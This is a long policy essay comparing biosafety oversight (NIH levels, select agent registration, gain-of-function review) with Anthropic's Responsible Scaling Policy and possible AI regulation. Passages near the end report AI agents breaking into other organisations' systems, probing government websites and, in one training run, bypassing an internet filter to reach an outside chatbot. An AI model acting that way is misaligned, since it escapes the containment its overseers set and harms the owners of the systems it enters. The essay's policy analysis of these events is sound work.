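Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on biosafety levels. More dangerous models were to get stricter safeguards, just as more dangerous microbes do. But biologists usually know what a microbe can do before they order it, while a developer has to train a model and then test it. Anthropic therefore wrote the policy as a series of conditional promises, which were meant to work like this:

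1. Anthropic describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This is the capability threshold.
2. It tests its models for that ability at regular intervals.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic applies the next set of safeguards. At ASL-3 these include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
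4. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic stops until they are.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

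Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month, and Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. This resembles what happened in Cambridge, except that the Cambridge council made the safety rules themselves binding. A law that requires a company to publish a framework can leave the company to choose most of what goes into it.

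Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and some of these reports will require outside review.

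Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

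Competition is a factor in all of this. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cites "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

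The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The critics have the stronger argument about the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise as one to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The promise covered the case where Anthropic could not build the safeguards, so that inability is an odd reason to withdraw it. Vague thresholds are also a weak reason, since Anthropic had already handled doubtful cases by applying the stricter safeguards.

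Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would not make the world safer. The scientists of 1974 could stop because their rivals stopped too, and no Cambridge laboratory fell behind its neighbour by obeying the ordinance. One company cannot create those conditions by writing a policy for itself. Anthropic could also have kept its pledge in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected that option.

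### Who can lower the level

| | NIH Guidelines | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the levels | NIH, with public comment on major changes | Anthropic |
| Who assigns one | The researcher proposes it and the committee decides | Anthropic, after testing the model |
| Who can raise it | The committee or NIH | Anthropic |
| Who can lower it | NIH, apart from a few cases left to the committee | Anthropic |
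| Penalty for ignoring it | Loss of NIH money | Bad publicity |

NIH has amended its Guidelines 28 times since July 1994, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July. Frequent revision does not imply bad faith. However, Anthropic can revise its own policy, but the biologists who must follow the Guidelines cannot rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

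Anthropic can relax its own safety rules without outside approval, and its log of changes contains examples. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes the tests worse. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model. It activated ASL-3 eight days later. Each change may have been reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed both. But a university laboratory that wanted to relax a biosafety level 3 requirement shortly before starting work would have needed to persuade someone outside the university.

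Since April 2026, Anthropic has given a small part of this role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, and the choice of reviewer requires their approval. Neither power lets them block revisions to the policy.

An AI company could copy NIH's approach without waiting for Congress. Its staff could tighten a safeguard at any time, but would need the consent of the trustees or an outside evaluator to loosen one or move a threshold. The company could still abandon the arrangement whenever it liked, which a university cannot do if it wants NIH's money.

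## The Federal Select Agent Program: registering who holds dangerous pathogens

Anyone in the United States who wants to keep any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must first register with the federal government, whether they work for a university, a drug company or the Army. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, these select agent rules also bind companies that take no NIH money. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten animals and crops, and some agents fall under both.

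### From mail-order plague to a national register

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for using a false letterhead. Congress responded with a 1996 law on the transfer of dangerous agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. A laboratory that already had plague and never shipped any still did not have to report it.

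In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which made 22 people ill and killed five of them. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people, such as those convicted of serious crimes, from possessing listed agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 then extended the registration requirement from facilities that transferred these agents to those that possessed them, and the new rules took effect in February 2003.

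The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had authorised access to anthrax at a government laboratory, and a register of authorised users would have included his name.

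### What a laboratory has to do

Suppose a small company wants to test a new antibiotic against plague. It would have to do roughly the following:

1. It applies for registration, listing the agents, the rooms, the people and the planned work. Inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years.
2. It names a responsible official. The Code of Federal Regulations requires this person to have authority to act for the company and to be physically present on site, so a lawyer at head office would not do.
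3. It sends the FBI the name of everyone who will have access. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security databases, and repeats the check every three years.
4. It keeps an inventory, secures the agents, and writes plans for accidents and theft. It needs permission each time it sends an agent to another laboratory.
5. It reports any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes a needlestick or a spill outside a protective cabinet.
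6. It accepts inspections, some of them unannounced.

The company also needs approval to add a room or change its research aims. Officials approved 960 such amendments in 2024. The programme is called registration, but in practice it is a licence, because nobody may start work until the government agrees.

Since 2012 the government has placed the agents most suited to a mass attack, including anthrax, Ebola and plague, in a group called Tier 1. Organisations that hold these agents must meet extra security standards and assess whether each person is trustworthy, both before granting access and while it lasts. About half of registered organisations hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

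The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* sets fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, limits that inflation adjustments have since raised. The health department's inspector general can impose these fines for each violation, and the programme can also suspend or revoke a registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Possession by restricted persons*, someone barred from access who knowingly possesses a listed agent faces up to ten years in prison.

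The most recent annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230, of which 17 percent were commercial and 13 percent federal |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused after FBI checks | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Thefts and losses | No thefts, nine losses |
| Releases | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | None |

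None of the releases made anybody ill. Only 83 came from registered organisations. The other 190 came from places such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. The law exempts these laboratories if they report a listed agent once they identify it, then destroy it or pass it to a registered holder. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked for unregistered organisations. Most known exposures therefore happened outside registered laboratories, typically before anyone had identified the hazard.

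### Unreported infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a feverish illness that can last for months, while cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the bacterium. The university did not tell CDC until April 2007. By then the Sunshine Project, the campaign group that had investigated biosafety committees in 2004, was requesting documents under the Texas public records law. The university had also not reported that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

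CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work in April and suspended all its work with listed agents on 30 June 2007. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the programme's history. The suspension was probably the heavier punishment, since it interrupted the work of several research groups for months, including that of people who had done nothing wrong.

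Routine inspections had not uncovered the infections, and a request to the federal government probably would not have either. The statute bars the agencies from releasing accident notifications, or the names and locations of registered holders, under the federal freedom of information law. A public list of who keeps Ebola would help a thief. But the law does not require officials to withhold national totals, yet the programme published its first annual report only in June 2016, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016).

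### Who inspects the inspector

The most embarrassing failures happened at the government's own laboratories. In June 2014, staff in a high-containment laboratory at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the material to colleagues who worked with much less protection. About a week later they found that bacteria had grown on a plate left in the incubator. More than 70 employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill.

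The following May, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, which killed spores with radiation and shipped them for research and detector testing. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than a decade. The material had reached nearly 200 laboratories, in every state and several other countries. Dugway had tested its batches, but the tests used too little material to reliably detect a few surviving spores.

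Dead anthrax is exempt from the select agent rules, so the recipients had no reason to register or take precautions. The dangerous step at both Atlanta and Dugway was deciding that a sample no longer counted as a select agent. In 2017 the government tightened the rules on how laboratories must prove that a method of killing an agent works.

CDC reviewed its own inspectors in 2015. The review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, called the enforcement options "limited and difficult to scale" to the range of problems that inspections find. Some laboratories had also complained that inspectors varied in skill and approach. The review recommended a trial of severity scores for findings, similar to the colour codes that the NRC had by then used for its reactor findings for about 15 years.

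The programme has a conflict of interest that better scoring does not solve. GAO pointed out in 2017 that the two agencies running the programme also operate laboratories registered with it. They deal with this partly by having Agriculture lead inspections of CDC's laboratories and CDC lead inspections of Agriculture's. That is better than self-inspection, but each agency may be lenient because the other will soon inspect it. Penalties are also weaker for federal laboratories. A fine only moves money from one government account to another, and the ten-year prison term does not apply to authorised government activity.

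This matters because federal laboratories account for about 30 percent of all access approvals, far more than their share of registrations. The obvious remedy would be an independent regulator with no laboratories of its own, though it would still need reliable funding. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) reports that a 43-day funding lapse in autumn 2025 limited its work, but it still sent 88 percent of that year's 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 working days.

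### What a list leaves out

A list is easy to apply because a laboratory's possession of a listed agent, such as the plague bacterium, is a yes-or-no question. Officials must consider how contagious an agent is, how ill it makes people and whether treatments exist, and they must review the list at least every two years. They can still be slow to add agents. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, but officials did not list the virus that caused it until 2012.

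Altered agents are a harder problem. Officials remove weakened strains from the list so that scientists can study them without the full security rules. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching a weakened, exempt strain of plague. The strain was harmless to most people because it could not take up iron properly, but he had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron. The programme states that no worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, which is accurate only because his strain was off the list.

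The opposite problem occurs when scientists make a mild agent more dangerous. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not listed, so officials added hybrids of it that carry disease-causing genes from the original SARS virus. Making such a hybrid also requires advance approval, as do a few other experiments, such as giving listed agents certain kinds of drug resistance. The programme received only two such requests in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and granted both. The rules would not cover an alteration that nobody has thought to describe.

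Outdated legal text can also block a prosecution. In 2018, a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing ricin, a listed poison, because officials had moved the list to another regulation and the criminal statute still cited the old one. Congress rewrote the law the next year to clarify which agents it covered, according to a report to the U.S. Congress.

A register covers only those who know what they have and declare it. In July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold room on the NIH campus found six forgotten vials of smallpox, two of which still contained live virus. The article *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting* cites a federal notice reporting at least 100 discoveries of listed agents in unregistered facilities since 2003.

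### The cost to research

Scientists have complained about the programme from the start. Their best-known grievance is the case of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, who told his university in January 2003 that 30 vials were missing. After the FBI questioned him, he said he had destroyed them. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges related to the vials but convicted him of an illegal shipment to Tanzania and many financial offences, and he went to prison. Many colleagues thought that prosecutors had made an example of him. Researchers learned from the case that reporting a loss could lead to an FBI investigation.

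The programme still notifies the FBI of losses. It did so for all nine in 2024, and eight turned out to be record-keeping problems. A National Academies committee argued in 2009 that counting vials is a poor way to protect pathogens, because a thief can take a tiny sample without changing the count and then grow more. The committee preferred to control who has access to the stocks.

Dias and colleagues tried to measure the cost of the new laws in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws with research on an unlisted bacterium. The laws had not reduced the amount of work on dangerous strains, but each paper cost two to five times as much research money afterward. Biodefence funding also rose very quickly after 2001, and sudden increases tend to produce fewer papers per dollar, so the laws probably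 account for only part of the higher cost per paper.

Approval can also be slow. Twelve applications from earlier years were still pending during 2024, two of them from 2019. A university might tolerate such a delay, but an AI company that waited five years for a certificate would miss several generations of models.

### Vetted staff and guarded weights

An AI version of the program would register frontier developers, vet the people with access to their most capable models, and require developers to protect model weights and report incidents. Mitch and colleagues already include registration and inspection in their strictest option, and they would add quarterly risk reports and protection for whistleblowers. Penalties would rise in steps, so regulators would not have to choose between mild and drastic measures, a choice that CDC's reviewers disliked. Drawing on seven existing regimes, Mitch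 and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement, and that security gaps become more common if any of these is weak.

They also suggest a much lighter option, in which the government would give AI developers more access to its vetting programmes and to the teams it uses to test security by hacking. This would be voluntary, so companies could start before Congress passed any law. But a government check finds only what is already on record. In 2024, the select agent programme refused about one person for every 234 approvals, mostly over immigration status or criminal convictions. Someone like Ivins would probably have passed, so a developer would also need rules that prevent any employee from copying a model alone.

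In one respect, model weights are easier to guard than bacteria. A thief needs only a speck of anthrax but would have to take nearly all of a very large file. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines storing them to 100 kilobytes a second, it would take about 116 days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such limits. They would not stop a thief who walked out with a storage drive, so physical security still matters.

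In the intrusions of 2026, the companies' own agents broke into other people's systems. Vetting staff and securing model weights would have helped little, because no employee was disloyal and nobody stole a model. A register would need to record what each automated agent has access to, and the containment rules would have to apply to those agents. The incident-reporting rule would have helped more, because a pathogen laboratory has to report a release immediately to an authority that expects such reports, whereas OpenAI took about a month to report the Medicare breach after recording it.

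### Could the government do this without a new law?

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the legal research organisation Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), examines what federal agencies could do with the powers they already have. It sorts those powers into eleven groups, ordered by likely usefulness, with the select agent statute last. It concludes that they could not support a complete system of tracking and licensing.

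That statute tells the health department to set security measures that prevent terrorists from getting listed agents. Read very broadly, this could include controls on AI models that would help someone make such an agent. LawAI thinks the department interprets its powers too narrowly to try this, and that courts would probably stop it if it did. The department might be able to oversee models designed for drug discovery or gene editing, but it lacks the money and expertise to oversee general-purpose models.

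The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the President direct industry for national defence. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers of certain powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. That was the closest the United States has come to a federal register of frontier developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress must also renew the Act periodically.

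Other powers would cover parts of the problem:

- Export controls can require a licence to send weights abroad, and officials can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter, as they did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. They generally do not apply to software that anyone can download.
- The Federal Trade Commission could treat careless development as an unfair business practice. In past data security cases it has won settlements that required outside audits, and in some cases the company had to delete a model. But it mainly protects consumers and has little experience with weapons.
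- The Atomic Energy Act might apply to a model that could work out nuclear weapons secrets from public information, since such information is secret from birth. A court could well find that this violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

None of these offers a secure basis for a register. On their first day in office, a new president can end an arrangement that depends on a predecessor's order, and companies that expected this would have good reason to put off expensive security work. The select agent programme rests on a statute passed by Congress and has lasted under four presidents.

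### What would be on the list

An inspector can tell roughly how dangerous a pathogen is from its name, but somebody has to test an AI model to learn how dangerous it is. Regulators could therefore list a dangerous model only after someone had tested it, and a new version could make the list obsolete within weeks.

The government could instead register developers by something known in advance, such as the computing power they plan to use. It could also list dangerous abilities rather than models. One entry might be giving a beginner real help in growing a listed pathogen, and another might be breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Every new model from a registered developer would start under the strictest rules. If tests found none of the listed abilities, the regulator could move it to a lighter tier.

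This would be expensive, because harmless models would also spend weeks in tight containment. The hospital figures suggest it would be worth it, since most people exposed to listed pathogens in 2024 worked outside registered laboratories. The incidents at Atlanta and Dugway suggest the regulator should be most careful when it decides that something is safe. A test that found no anthrax growth did not prove that the spores were dead, and a test may likewise miss a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that later found such an ability would have to report it at once and return the model to the strict tier, much as a hospital laboratory must report anthrax it finds in a sample.

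The arrangement could not work once a model's developer had published the weights. Everyone who downloaded the file would become a holder, and the government would have no practical way to register or inspect them all, so it would have to decide before publication.

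## Gain-of-function review: approval before an experiment is done

A scientist who has registered and secured a pathogen can still make it more dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, such as getting bacteria to produce insulin, but experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful are disputed. Since 2012, the US government has tried to decide in advance which of these experiments it will fund, and in 2026 it banned federal funding for some of them.

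### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported making forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 had rarely spread from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air survived, so these viruses were less deadly than early accounts suggested.

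NIH had helped pay for both projects. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could become contagious among mammals, since some virologists doubted it could. They also wanted to learn which genetic changes health officials should look for in birds. Critics replied that few countries tested birds thoroughly enough to use that information, and that an accident could start a pandemic like the one the work was meant to prevent.

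In December 2011 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. But nobody had a system for giving those details only to the officials and scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts of both papers and reversed its position, voting 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad. Both papers appeared in full within months.

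The viruses already existed by the time anyone argued about publication. Editors could have kept the method secret, but they could have done nothing about an accident in Rotterdam or Wisconsin. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the new federal rules that followed about a month after the pause ended.

### Rules for funding, 2014 to 2025

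In October 2014, a few months after the anthrax accident at the CDC and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials at NIH, the White House paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. The government asked scientists who already had grants to pause that work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them.

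The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. An agency that wanted to fund an experiment likely to create an especially dangerous pathogen had to refer it to a departmental committee. The committee considered the risks, the benefits and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. By early 2023 it had examined three projects. The framework defined the experiments it covered narrowly, with exceptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, and the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether to refer it.

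COVID-19 gave critics another argument for wider rules, because it showed them that a virus can be disastrous while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The advisory board proposed broader coverage in January 2023, and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy covered more experiments than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

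COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy vastly expanded the list of agents and experiments needing review and placed substantial new burdens on staff. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was mainly disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

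The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. In July 2025, NIH suspended 40 projects, and Reason (2025) found that even critics of gain-of-function research faulted the selection because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

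### The ban of July 2026

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published on 28 July. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund work that aims to produce one of these outcomes, produces one, or has a "substantial risk" of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society.

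In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and says it bans experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy also bans creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

Work that might produce one of the outcomes, but probably won't, goes through a review:

1. The researcher compares the proposal with the list and signs a statement about whether it could fall under the policy.
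2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps her weigh the risks and benefits. They also write a plan for keeping the work clear of the ban.
3. A single federal review body checks the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. In an emergency it can take 30 days or less.
4. The funding agency decides whether to pay.
5. If the research later seems to meet the definition of banned work, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

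The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work was not covered. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The ban applies to federal funding. An institution that takes federal money must also look for such research among its privately funded projects and report it once a year, but a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the country would take a new law. The policy exempts purely computational work unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. A scientist may therefore use software to design a dangerous virus without review until she proposes to make it.

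The policy requires agencies to issue guidance for carrying it out, but it gives two deadlines. One passage allows 120 days, which ended on 17 November, and another allows 180, which will end in mid-January 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a client note on 17 November but mentioned no agency guidance. The suspension ordered in May 2025 continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), paused projects stay on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. According to a Chinese report from September, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), there were 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

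### Judging a result before anyone has it

A reviewer has to decide whether an experiment will produce something dangerous, even though scientists usually run experiments because they don't know what will happen. The policy tells reviewers to look for outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and to ignore those that are possible but highly unlikely, but it gives no figure for either.

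A researcher's aim is a poor guide to how dangerous an experiment is. In work published in 2001, Australian scientists altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control mouse plagues by making the animals infertile. The altered virus killed naturally resistant mice and even some vaccinated ones. Nobody had proposed making a deadlier pox virus, so a review committee could easily have approved the experiment.

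NIH had a less dramatic surprise with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the planned work on bat coronaviruses did not need review under the 2017 framework, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had not reported this result as promptly as the grant required, but EcoHealth disputed that. NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

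Experts can disagree enormously about risk, even for a virus that already exists. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on a contagious and virulent flu virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic in any year. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would do so less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, so a board could not sensibly average them. They differ largely because Fouchier gave much more credit to his laboratory's precautions.

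An example with invented numbers shows why reviewers are criticised both for blocking harmless research and for letting dangerous research through. Suppose scientists submit 1,000 proposals, five of which would create a dangerous pathogen. If reviewers recognise 80 percent of the dangerous proposals and wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones, they will stop four of the five dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones. If they demanded stronger evidence of danger, they would stop fewer harmless projects but probably miss more dangerous ones.

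The duty to stop partway through an experiment therefore matters as much as the first approval, since it applies once there is some evidence. It depends on a scientist recognising an alarming result and reporting it quickly, even though the report could end her project. The penalties for not reporting give her a reason to come forward, but the audits described in the policy check what researchers said before they started, so they may not reveal what happened later.

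### Would an independent board do better?

The molecular biologist Alina Chan wants one regulator with authority over all research that could start a pandemic, including privately funded work. In an August 2026 essay in the *New York Times*, she called for a binding standard "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers doing the work" or the agencies funding it. The quotation comes from The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. The Defender is published by a group that campaigns against vaccines, but Chan's argument does not depend on the group's views. She cited a review that found about 300 laboratory infections between 2000 and 2021, which is probably an undercount because reporting is voluntary.

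The 2017 framework supports her point about funders, because an agency that never referred an experiment for review avoided delays and arguments. Under the 2026 policy, the funding agencies set up the federal review body and can reject its recommendations. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) asks who will choose the body's members and what gap it is supposed to fill.

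A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Risky Research Review Act*, would create a stronger body, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Its nine members would be a director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert, and all but the director would have to come from outside the government. The President would appoint the members but could remove them only for cause. Applicants would have to state under penalty of perjury whether their research was high-risk. The board would then have 120 days to decide by majority vote whether an agency could fund the research and what minimum safety measures it needed, and the agency would have to follow the decision.

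Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. Their committee approved it that July, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, and Paul reported the Senate version (U.S. Senate, 2025) to the full chamber without amendment in September. It has not become law, and PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* lists the House version as still in committee. Both bills will expire when the new Congress begins in early January 2027. Even this board would have no authority over research funded entirely with private money.

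Many virologists are more worried about what the rules cover than about who applies them. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says that shutting down the broad categories of research in the July policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the immunologist Gigi Gronvall is quoted as thinking the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. She had warned in *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* that earlier proposals would weaken the country's ability to prevent and treat disease.

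Their complaint applies, for example, to a company developing an antiviral drug, which normally checks whether a virus can evolve resistance to it. Drug regulators expect to see the results, yet the policy's list, read literally, covers such an experiment. Most of these studies would be exempt because they could not seriously harm society, but a scientist who judges that wrongly could lose years of funding. That risk may well lead scientists to choose other topics. It is also doubtful that the paused tuberculosis projects could seriously harm society, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

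Lipsitch, who approved of most of the 2024 policy, told Reardon that the ways officials might apply the new one "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His concern that it could be too restrictive is notable because he is unlikely to want weak rules.

Oversight could have both an independent board and clear definitions. The board could publish its reasons in each case, leaving out dangerous details, so that later applicants could see what it approves and rejects. The July policy requires only an annual public report on the recommendations. The bill instead names many pathogens, including Ebola, plague and SARS-related viruses, and lets the board add more. Most researchers could quickly check whether the bill covers their work, but a list would not have helped with the altered mousepox virus.

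### Approval before a training run

In the AI version, a developer would need permission before each large training run. The application would describe the planned computing power, the reinforcement learning tasks, the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the containment measures, and the results that would make the developer stop the run. Some researchers propose requiring this permission as the last stage in gradually tightening the rules.

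AI developers can make one forecast far more precisely than virologists can. As they use more computing power, a model's average error in predicting text, known as its loss, falls along a smooth curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power, a and b are numbers fitted to smaller models, with b negative, and c is the error that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also reported that some abilities were hard to predict. A reviewer could know the loss to several digits in advance without knowing whether the model could break into a hospital's network.

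Developers have a practical advantage because they save copies of a model as it trains. A regulator could approve the first part of a run, have outsiders test the saved copy, and then approve or refuse the next part. This would be better than a single decision at the start. The review could also be quicker than the 90 days allowed for biological proposals, which is about as long as a large training run often takes.

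Defining dangerous training runs would be as hard as defining dangerous virology. A model that can find software flaws for the owner to fix can also find them for an attacker. A ban on training for "offensive" abilities would either stop useful defensive work or allow almost anything the developer called defensive. An approval rule could instead require stricter containment for any run expected to produce such abilities.

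Prior approval works less well when AI systems help to build their successors, which some bills in Congress would cover, because there may be no single experiment to approve. Agents can write code, test it and choose the next test many times a day, and an official who had to approve each step would soon stop reading the requests. It would make more sense to approve the arrangement as a whole: what the agents may change, how much computing power they may use without further approval, and who must agree before a model they helped to build is used in the research. Deciding to use that model is the closest equivalent to creating a new virus, because the model might then shape the one after it.

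Since frontier developers do not depend on grants, an AI review board would need a law that covered companies whoever paid for their work.

### The pauses of 2014 and 2026

Between July and September 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face". The company's "Path to Astra" adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks.

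OpenAI's second pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. AP linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

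| | Federal funding pause, 2014 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | New money for certain flu, SARS and MERS experiments | Product-related reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Outside cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training tasks | Other training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
| How long | Three years and two months | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks for the training tasks | No end date announced |
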